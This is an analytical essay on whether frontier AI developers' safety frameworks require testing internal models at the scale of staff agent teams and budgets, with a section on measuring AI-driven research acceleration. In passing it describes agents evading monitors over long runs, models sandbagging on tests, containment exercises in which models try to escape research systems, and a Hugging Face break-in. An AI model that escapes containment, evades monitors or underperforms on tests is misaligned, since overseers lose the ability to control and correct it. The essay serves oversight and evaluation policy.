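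In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. The agents had general-purpose tools: a command line, a file editor, the version-control system Git and a shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours and used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as before. Martin and colleagues also describe an obstacle that could defeat an evaluation team. When all the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Anthropic eventually gave each agent its own virtual machine.

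Formalizing a known proof is harmless, and no framework has a threshold for mathematics, but the case shows the scale at which a company's staff can run a model. Does the company's framework require evaluators to test the model's hacking or AI research abilities with a comparable number of agents and tokens? Anthropic's staff ran one of the company's own models this way, so applying the question to OpenAI and Google means supposing that their staff had done the same with theirs.

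### The deciding words

The table shows a verdict for each of the two requirements. "Implied" means a fair reader could find the duty in the text, but the company could reasonably deny having it.

| Text | Internal-only models | Verdict | Staff scaffolds and budgets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "significant agents deployed only internally" | Explicit | "best presently-available scaffolds", to match an "adversary" | Implied |
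| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "in some cases internally" | Explicit but limited | "state-of-the-art evaluations" | Silent |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Assessment before "first external deployment"; review of "high-risk internal deployments" | Implied | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | Implied |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Explicit | "significant effort" | Silent |
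| EU code of practice | "Use" includes the company's own use | Implied | "expected use context" | Explicit on scaffolds, implied on budgets |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks must cover risks from internal use | Explicit on risk, implied on testing | No level of effort | Silent |

No text is rated "explicit" without qualification in both verdict columns. The developers with the clearest mentions of internal models say the least about how to test them. The EU's code is the clearest about scaffolds, but it was written for models that companies put on the market.

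### OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework's scope clause covers any "agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including agents that only OpenAI's staff use. An agentic system ordinarily includes the software around the model, and on that reading OpenAI would have to test a team of agents together with its task graph and tools. The framework also applies when OpenAI changes an existing model's deployment conditions so much that earlier reports on the model no longer fit. Going from one agent to a thousand could reasonably count as such a change.

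OpenAI's elicitation clause, which seems written with outsiders in mind, calls for evaluations that approximate what an adversary could extract from the "deployment candidate model". Both terms could still be read to include internal use. If a model is for staff only, the deployment candidate is whatever OpenAI is about to give them. The adversary could also be internal. OpenAI separately considers malicious users and misaligned models when it chooses safeguards, and its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. A malicious employee could use the company's best scaffolds, and so could a misaligned model running inside one. On this reading, the "best presently-available scaffolds" would be OpenAI's own.

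But according to the same clause, its measures approximate what "threat actors attempting to misuse the model" could elicit. A researcher who uses a thousand agents to speed up AI development isn't misusing the model, and has a harness that an outside criminal doesn't. A misaligned model doesn't fit the description either, because the threat comes from the model itself.

The scope clause also applies only if a deployment might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A new internal harness for Astra, which OpenAI already treats as Critical for cybersecurity, would therefore need another cyber assessment only if it made the existing reports inapplicable. When coverage is unclear, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

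The framework would probably have required OpenAI to evaluate a Fermat-sized agent system in some way if OpenAI considered it a substantial advance, but not to run the evaluation at that scale. Automated tests with a single agent could have been enough.

The scaffold used in testing affects internal deployment as well as release. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. If evaluators test a model as a single agent and place it below High, staff can run it in large teams of agents without the safeguards that a better test would have triggered.

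OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement gives the best argument for testing models with the scaffolds and budgets that its staff use. A model reaches the High level when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The definition doesn't mention test conditions, but evaluators can't estimate that impact with a scaffold the researchers don't use, or with a budget far below the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using by October.

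OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also applies "in some cases" to internal models, but only with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. California's law gives that risk as just one example of what can go wrong with internal use. An obedient model that greatly accelerated AI research inside the company would seem to fall outside OpenAI's framework.

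The framework does cover loss of control, and that risk is a reason to run long tests. At the highest tier, a model can work autonomously for "extended, sustained periods" and monitors can't reliably detect it evading control. An hour-long test is weak evidence about an agent that works for eleven days and has far more opportunities to get around a monitor. But the framework doesn't set the length of a test, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The Fermat run could have led to an evaluation of whether the agents evaded oversight, but OpenAI would have chosen its scale.

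OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond both documents. In November, OpenAI described separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI considers whether an internal model's protections are sufficient for its "capabilities and access", but hasn't said whether evaluators measure those capabilities with the tools employees will have.

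### Google

Google's framework requires a critical capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. If a model has reached one of the framework's capability levels for AI research or misalignment, a governance body must also accept the remaining risk before any high-risk internal deployment. But Google might put a model to high-risk internal use months before release, when the full assessment that would show whether it has reached such a level isn't yet due.

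On a generous reading, a rule about internal models at a certain level implies an earlier test, because the rule has no effect unless somebody checks whether a model is at that level. Google says it carries out its risk management process throughout development, on various versions of a model, but it does so "as appropriate", and the only firm deadline for the full assessment is external release. A Google employee who wanted a test before an internal project like the Fermat run could cite the framework's purpose, but no deadline that requires the test.

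The wording on scaffolds is more promising. Evaluators seek to assess systems that people "will likely" produce with the model, and if Google's own researchers have already built a harness, such a system already exists. Google also expects "systems of models integrated with workflows" to accelerate AI research. It gives this as a reason not to require even stricter protection of the weights, but it is an equally good reason not to test the model only in isolation.

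A model reaches the highest level for AI research in Google's safety framework when it can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A team of ten researchers costs a company thousands of dollars a day. To rule out that a model has reached this level, evaluators would need to give it a similar budget and a scaffold suited to the team's work.

The argument for testing under staff conditions is much weaker for hacking and weapons. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. It considers background checks, access restrictions and similar baseline controls sufficient against insiders, so its evaluators have little reason to reproduce an insider's tools. Even for AI research, Google may rely partly on evidence of its own progress, so the Fermat run would not clearly have triggered a test beforehand.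 By release, the wording would support a test at that scale for AI research, but Google could run a smaller one because the wording includes "seek to" and "appropriate".

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy had been in force for a month when the Fermat run began. It requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

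Six billion tokens is large by any ordinary standard, but the work may not have been fully autonomous. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports limited human guidance, and Martin and colleagues credit a researcher with directing the agents. It is also debatable whether the work was research, since Andrew Wiles had published the proof in 1995. The agents still had to work out an enormous number of intermediate steps, though, and mathematicians generally regard such formalization as research.

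No researcher directed the agents in the November run, but it lasted little more than a day and reused 47 lemmas from the earlier formalization, and Anthropic called it a toy experiment. A cautious lawyer could exclude both runs from the clause about large-scale autonomous work, the August run because a human guided it and the November run because an experiment isn't a deployment. That would be rather unhelpful, though the clause was presumably meant for models that do AI research day after day.

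If the August run did count, Anthropic would have had to document capability and alignment evaluations of the model, and their results, in a Risk Report. The policy would not have required those evaluations to use Prove2Me, dozens of agents or billions of tokens. A small-scale test of one agent would have satisfied the rule, even though the model would have been in scope because staff were running it at large scale.

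The reporting deadline is also loose. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Even if Anthropic had made that determination on the first day of the Fermat run, the run would have ended 19 days before the deadline. A later report must explain any decision to deploy such a model internally, but the policy doesn't require the model to pass a test before deployment.

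As with OpenAI, the threshold is the best argument for realistic budgets. Anthropic considers its automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If one researcher costs the company $2,000 a day (an invented figure), a model could cost $10,000 a day to do the same work and still meet the threshold. A test with a $60 budget can't rule out that a model meets it, however well the scaffold works.

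Anthropic's policy mentions internal tools once, in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says there that developers with such models should make sure that even malicious employees couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe, which requires accounting for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". This is the policy's clearest acknowledgment that staff can do more with a model than customers can. But it is advice about protections, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

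### California and the EU

SB 53 covers internal use, so large developers can't lawfully ignore a model just because they don't sell it, but they can choose the test conditions. A California developer planning a project the size of the Fermat run would need a process for assessing the risk, but that process could consist mostly of monitoring and expert judgement. If the developer's framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", the law alone does little to settle which cases.

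The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering internal scaffolds and budgets. It requires evaluations to at least match a model's expected use, which seems to include use by the company itself. If a company planned to run a model internally in a harness with dozens of agents, its evaluators would have to match that setup. After August, Anthropic knew that its staff had used one model this way, and it would have to take that into account when testing the next one.

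The code covers token budgets less directly than scaffolds. A scaffold given a hundredth of the tokens is hardly "equivalent" for a task that needs them all, but the code doesn't say that the budget must match that of the company's largest project.

The main argument against coverage is that the code supports the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the European market. A research model that never leaves the company may fall outside them. If the company planned to keep using a harness like the one in the Fermat run, the code would probably have required a test with that harness for a model intended for customers, but probably not for one that stayed in the research department.

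### Is testing at staff scale reasonable?

Evaluators need to give the model the same kind of help on a dangerous task that it gets on a harmless one, such as a shared record of which parts of a network the agents have already explored, but they don't have to copy a harness exactly. A developer could object that Prove2Me is built for mathematics, so attaching it to a hacking evaluation would be the wrong test and achieve nothing. That is true of the August harness but much less so of the November one, whose database, version control and separate machines would suit almost any project that agents can divide.

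Cost is a better objection. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, a run of 6 billion tokens would cost $150,000 and ten runs would cost $1.5 million, excluding input tokens. Evaluators would need to test more than one task. They could reduce the cost by testing first at 50 million, 500 million and 2 billion tokens and skipping the full-scale run if the score had levelled off. They would also need to vary the number of agents.

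Time is less of a problem than it seems. Two eleven-day runs fit back to back within the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code, and developers can do separate runs in parallel.

The Hugging Face break-in made it hard to dismiss the danger of running a large team of agents on hacking tasks. Anthropic's November set-up shows one way to contain such a team. The agents had no internet access, a classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. OpenAI already runs a similar exercise as a test. Since the break-in, it has had teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research systems, reach the live internet and contact agents they should be isolated from. This measures whether the containment holds, rather than what the models could do to a bank or a power company,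 but it shows that a developer can use its best models to attack a target under internal conditions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also gives direct evidence that ordinary tests miss what happens in internal use. It describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which employees saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. The failures were unwanted actions, not hidden abilities, so they don't show that OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. But OpenAI attributed them to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. Persistence also gives a model more opportunities to succeed at something evaluators thought it couldn't do.

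OpenAI is still working to close this gap. Its *How we measure alignment* lists wider coverage of deployment harnesses, realistic research workloads and longer interactions as an active focus of its evaluation work. That passage concerns alignment tests, but a developer that thinks those tests should resemble actual research work would have trouble justifying capability tests that don't.

### Proposals to close the gap

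The simplest proposal is to test a model before staff use it widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked companies whether outsiders had tested their models before or after broad internal deployment. One company said that external tests of situational awareness, scheming and hacking had come before, and another said that its external tests had come after. The survey also asked how much safety testing companies required for internal deployment, and one answer option was that they had no formal requirements.

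Earlier testing would fix the sequence problem in Google's framework and the delay in Anthropic's, but not the test conditions. A company could test a model the day before giving it to staff and still use a much weaker scaffold than the one staff use.

To find out whether the standards reach internal scaffolds and budgets, someone has to compare the evaluation with how staff actually work. Outside assessors could do this if they had enough access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people there for four months. One of its tasks is to check the claim that strong evaluations and red-teaming don't elicit subversion, meaning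 attempts by a model to work secretly against its developer. Apollo will have access to unreleased models and training checkpoints, along with the tools and computing power to run its own tests. It will publish a report on evaluations, internal deployment and whether monitors could detect subversion.

This is close to an independent check of elicitation under internal conditions, though it covers misalignment rather than dangerous capabilities in general. If Apollo found that OpenAI had tested for subversion with single agents while its researchers were running hundreds, Apollo could report it. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

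Several researchers think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

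Von Arx's criticism matters for elicitation because a list of approved scaffolds may be out of date within weeks. An engineer who works out how to keep 200 agents from duplicating one another's work will probably mention it in a chat channel long before anyone writes it up. Assessors who can't follow those conversations will struggle to tell whether a test used the developer's best tools. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused.

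A developer could also require a document before large internal projects, similar to the safety documentation that OpenAI wants for frontier training runs. It would state the largest team of agents and the largest budget that evaluators have tested, so staff could quickly see if a planned project far exceeded either.

OpenAI is also well placed to change the rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regards its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The smallest useful edit to the elicitation clause in the rewrite that Constantin reported would be to replace "the adversary" with anyone who will have access to the model, including employees, and to add the model itself, acting through the tools they give it. Evaluators would then have to use the company's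 own scaffolds whenever a threshold concerned internal use.

A rule about budgets needs a numerical limit, or staff will exceed the tested budgets without noticing. For example, a framework could forbid any internal project to use more than ten times the largest token budget evaluators had given that model on dangerous tasks. If they had tested up to 50 million tokens, the limit would be 500 million. The 31-million-token run on the Riemann hypothesis could go ahead, but both Fermat runs would have to wait for a larger test. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk, so a limit that tightened near a threshold would fit its approach.

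Staff could get around such a limit by splitting one project into twenty smaller ones, so the count would have to cover everything that agents did towards the same goal. The limit would also delay some harmless work, such as proofs in a sealed environment. A developer could allow exceptions for such work, as long as somebody outside the project team approved them and the larger test followed soon afterwards. An exception would address only the risk of that one project. Evaluators would still learn something new from the result, because a model that can organise a thousand copies of itself to finish a proof may be able to organise them for other things.

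## Observed internal progress in place of elicitation

A developer that can't easily reproduce its researchers' tools and budgets in a test can instead look at what the researchers achieve with them. If the company's models have already made its research faster, evaluators don't need to build a special harness to find out whether they can. Google makes this argument in a note in its Frontier Safety Framework about its thresholds for machine learning research and development (R&D).

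### Google's argument

Google accepts that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations have to be conservative. But as a frontier AI company, it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning R&D than it does. It may therefore use information about its own progress at accelerating this research, as well as evaluations, to judge whether it is at or near a threshold.

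The premise about other actors is sound for misuse. A state with stolen weights can spend years on one kind of attack, and thousands of novices can make more attempts than any test team. Google can learn little about misuse from its own work, because its staff don't build weapons.

The premise about research effort is less secure because "effort" could mean either research spending or how hard researchers try to get research out of the model. The second is what matters here, and a company can have an enormous research budget and make little use of agents. Google surely spends about as much on machine learning research as anyone, but its competitors use agents heavily. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day by October 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at the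 same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A rival that used agents more heavily than Google might get more research out of a Google model than Google does. In practice it would probably use its own model, so the premise holds well enough as long as Google's researchers also use agents heavily.

The premise doesn't extend to other sciences. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D also mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. A weapons laboratory could easily put more effort into its own field than an AI developer would.

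If a model has made research much faster, it has the ability. The lack of a speedup is weaker evidence that a model doesn't have the ability, because researchers may not have learned to use the model yet, or a shortage of computing power may be holding them back. A newly trained model has no record of speeding up research or failing to. Google sensibly keeps its evaluations, and says only that it "may" use the evidence from its own progress.

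### Thresholds defined by pace

Anthropic and OpenAI include the pace of progress in the thresholds themselves. Each company's models can meet the threshold either by what they can do or by how fast they improve.

| | Anthropic, automated R&D | OpenAI, Critical level for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
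| Pace | Double the rate of progress | A new generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 |
| Baseline | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI | Progress in 2024, for example from the model o1 to o3 |
| Duration | Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling | Several months |
| Cause | Plausibly automation, to a substantial degree | The model |
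| Company's response | Logging and analysis of all critical AI development, security research, alignment assessments, external review | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's threshold requires far faster progress than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example and calls this a lagging indicator. At that speed, it would have about three new generations of models before the indicator had held for even three months. Anthropic's threshold should be reached much sooner, but its planned response is milder.

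Anthropic's doubling of the pace of progress squares a year's growth in effective compute. In its example of a baseline year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9×. Two such years of progress in one would therefore mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81×, not 18×. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27×, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's fivefold pace, kept up for a whole year from the same baseline, would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000×.

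Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall AI progress by much less than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In this model, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would initially take a labour speed-up of 4× to 9×, and perhaps 10× after several months, because the easier ideas run out sooner. If AI doubled labour, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would then grow about 14× in a year instead of 9×, which is 1.2 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. The wording in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or overall progress,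 and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in capabilities.

The factor of five in Anthropic's other route in effect sets an inference budget, which the elicitation clauses lack. If 500 researchers cost $1 million a day, running the model to replace them may cost up to $5 million a day. An evaluation team is unlikely to spend that much on a test, but a company might spend it on ordinary research. The same budget also buys more inference as prices fall, so a model could cross the threshold simply because it became cheaper to run.

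### What a developer gains

When a developer observes its own research, the scaffolds and budgets are realistic because they are the ones its researchers actually use. Nobody has to decide whether "available" tools include those in another department, because researchers who want results will look for the best tools they can get. If their methods improve, for example because an engineer finds a better way to coordinate 200 agents, the gain will appear in the research without anyone rewriting an evaluation.

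Anthropic's tests of AI research had largely become too easy by early 2026, whereas real research doesn't run out of hard problems. Observing a model's everyday work may also catch some sandbagging, because a model that does badly only when it recognises a test could still reveal its ability there. Observation would miss a model that holds back in everyday work too.

### What Anthropic has measured

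Anthropic has published several kinds of evidence about its own speed-up, the simplest being employees' own reports. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal Slack polls. METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The answers roughly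 match Cotra's estimate of 10×, but both numbers are uncertain.

Anthropic also measures its staff's output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the work AI does, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means it could do most of a task from a general instruction with human oversight. No measured area was fully autonomous. The index is useful as an early indicator, but it doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, work done in sequence would be only 1.35 times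 as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain could be larger.

The most direct evidence about the threshold is how fast the models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports recent Anthropic estimates of at least 1.5× in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7× in the one for Haiku 5.5. From mid-August to late October, METR studied the same question inside Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This estimate is higher than the Haiku card's partly because it includes newer, unreleased models, so someone who can see only released models may miss some of the acceleration.

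Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4×. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

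The index consists of benchmark scores, so observed progress still depends on elicitation. The AI Security Institute found a trend about 60% steeper on cyber tasks when it gave models a larger token budget. Anthropic could underestimate how much progress had sped up if it tested old and new models with the same small budget, or overestimate it if it gave only the new models better scaffolds. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement.

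### Late, ambiguous and private evidence

A developer can observe a speed-up only after it has begun, and a trend takes months to become clear. In its stock-market filing of October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic added a week later, as Zinner noticed, that this had already happened. METR dates the change in the trend to October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met thirteen months later. The delay partly reflects doubts about the cause, but in those months Anthropic trained several more capable models. The words "or expect" in the policy let Anthropic act earlier, but only by relying on a forecast.

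Finding the cause of a speed-up is harder than measuring it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1× to 1.9×, its own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7×, which is less than a doubling. The threshold could still have been met, because Anthropic only requires it to be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of a doubling.

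The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If an earlier period had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, the measured 1.9× speedup would fall to about 1.6×.

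Outsiders can't check most of this, because they can't repeat a year of Anthropic's research the way they can repeat a benchmark on a released model. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable and will probably recur, since the best evidence of what speeds up research often shows others how to do it.

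Observation also misses abilities that researchers don't use. When OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra in August, any contribution Astra was making to that work stopped, though the model was as capable as before. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. If they use a new model the same way out of habit, they might not notice that it could run projects alone. Evaluators still have to test whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, because observation alone can't settle that unless the company actually replaces them.

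When computing power for experiments is scarce, even an AI ability that everyone uses can have little visible effect on overall progress. In Cotra's model, an AI that doubles researchers' labour speeds up overall progress by only about 20%. A gain that small does not stand out, because the choice of analysis alone can move the estimated speedup from 1.1× to 2.9×.

### How Anthropic used the evidence

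On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its earlier threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, its first Risk Report relied heavily on the survey of 16 employees. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's internal evidence couldn't support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but METR still agreed with it, partly because of its own conventional evaluations of the model.

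By August, Anthropic was comparing its pace directly with the threshold. Its public report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models of July 15 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have had trouble justifying that conclusion under its old rule, which required it to act as though a threshold had been crossed unless it could show otherwise.

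Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic filed its determination that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that this model did not seem to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because a company's pace can double without any one model being responsible. But Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for a future model were among the material it had kept out of METR's public report.

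McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would provide its own analysis of its pace and its standing against its policy within weeks. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards for training the next generation of models.

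## Which standard can be defended

A developer can defend an elicitation standard if even people who distrust the developer would accept the results. METR described much of what this takes in its 2024 protocol. It wanted an evaluation that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars, that a developer could specify in advance, and that outsiders could check without relying much on a few insiders' judgement. These aims, and the weaknesses of the standards now in use, suggest five criteria.

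### Five criteria

An elicitation standard should require evaluators to try as hard as the actor who could cause the harm. If they try less hard, their failure doesn't show that the actor will fail too. The Frontier Model Forum also wants evaluators to consider the actor's alternatives, since a state with expert hackers has little reason to spend $10 million getting a model to do what its own staff can already do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make a similar point, but expect such actors to invest heavily once models exceed human ability or can automate attacks on a large scale. They also give a reason to reject this standard, which is that the full abilities of the most capable states are classified, so evaluators would have to guess how much effort to match. Someone persuaded by this objection might prefer one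 high level of effort for every threat.

A result also has to stay valid until the next test, because the developer relies on it in the meantime. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers can't run evaluations constantly. They therefore have to forecast how capabilities will change between tests, and many people distrust such forecasts. The Frontier Model Forum would treat projections of capability as indicative only. Barnett and Thiergart call the usual assumptions behind these forecasts unjustifiable, because the warning signs and the dangerous ability might appear together, for example when a new elicitation method improves both at once. But a developer that refuses to forecast is still assuming that nothing important will change before the next test.

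An outsider should be able to check whether the evaluators made the required effort. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that frameworks are too vague to verify. He cites a UK government recommendation that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold, and a rule about elicitation effort should meet the same test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* warns that developers have an incentive to exploit loose wording when safeguards are costly. It also warns that with too many numbers, developers might tick boxes that soon go out of date instead of using their judgement. Developers defend flexible wording on similar grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of them, says that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid. That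 is a good argument for flexibility about the method, but not about the amount of effort.

The cost needs a limit, since otherwise nobody can tell when the developer has done enough. People who put the burden of proof on developers may disagree. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to give affirmative evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. On the second view, a developer that can't afford an adequate test shouldn't proceed. A cost limit is compatible with this view if reaching the limit without a clear result counts against the developer.

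Finally, a developer shouldn't be able to meet the standard by putting less effort into elicitation. Weak elicitation lowers the score, so the standard has to add back at least as much as was lost. A developer with a small model could object that it doesn't need a costly search. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) allows lighter elicitation for models far behind the frontier in measured capabilities or training compute. Training compute is the safer measure, because weak elicitation can't make it look smaller.

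### An invented model under every standard

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, and solving 60 would put it at the capability threshold. Evaluators try four set-ups.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic scaffold: one agent in a simple loop with a small token budget | 30 |
| Attacker's budget: a downloaded scaffold and what a criminal group could spend | 44 |
| Best public scaffold with a large budget | 52 |
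| The company's internal system: 50 agents with a shared database | 66 |

The next test is in six months. The evaluators forecast from retests of earlier models that new methods will add 10 tasks to each score by then. The developer also uses a safety buffer of 15 tasks, so its alert threshold is 45.

| Standard | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker matching | 44 | Below the threshold |
| Best available effort, public tools | 52 | Below |
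| Best available effort, all the company's tools | 66 | Above |
| Forecast from the attacker's score | 54 | Below |
| Forecast from the best public score | 62 | Above |
| Buffer, using the attacker's score | 44, against an alert at 45 | No alert |
| Buffer, using the best public score | 52, against an alert at 45 | Alert |
| No fixed standard | Any of the four scores | Up to the developer |

The findings differ, even though the model and tasks are the same, because the standards assume different users, dates and margins. The model is eight tasks below the threshold under one reading of "available" and six above it under another. The forecast changes the finding only if evaluators start from the best public score. Under a framework with no fixed standard, the developer could report the result of 30 and argue that the risk is low, or report all four results and argue that it isn't. Observed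 internal progress gives no finding, because the company's staff don't break into networks as part of their work.

Most of these results are a correct answer to some question. A criminal group could solve 44 tasks today and perhaps 54 by the next test, while agents working inside the company could solve 66 now. But a developer would be wrong to use the 44 to decide what its own agents may do, or to treat the 30 as the model's ability.

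Real gaps can be much larger than these. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a kind of software flaw. With a scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The model is old and the task is narrow, so the gap is probably unusual, but no developer would have chosen a buffer of 66 percentage points beforehand.

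### How the standards do on the criteria

| Standard | Right actor | Valid until next test | Checkable | Limited cost | Weak effort doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker matching | For misuse | No | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Best available effort | Usually | No | Depends on "available" | No | Partly |
| Foreseeable enhancements and forecasts | Depends on the score used | Yes, with a date | Afterwards | Yes | No |
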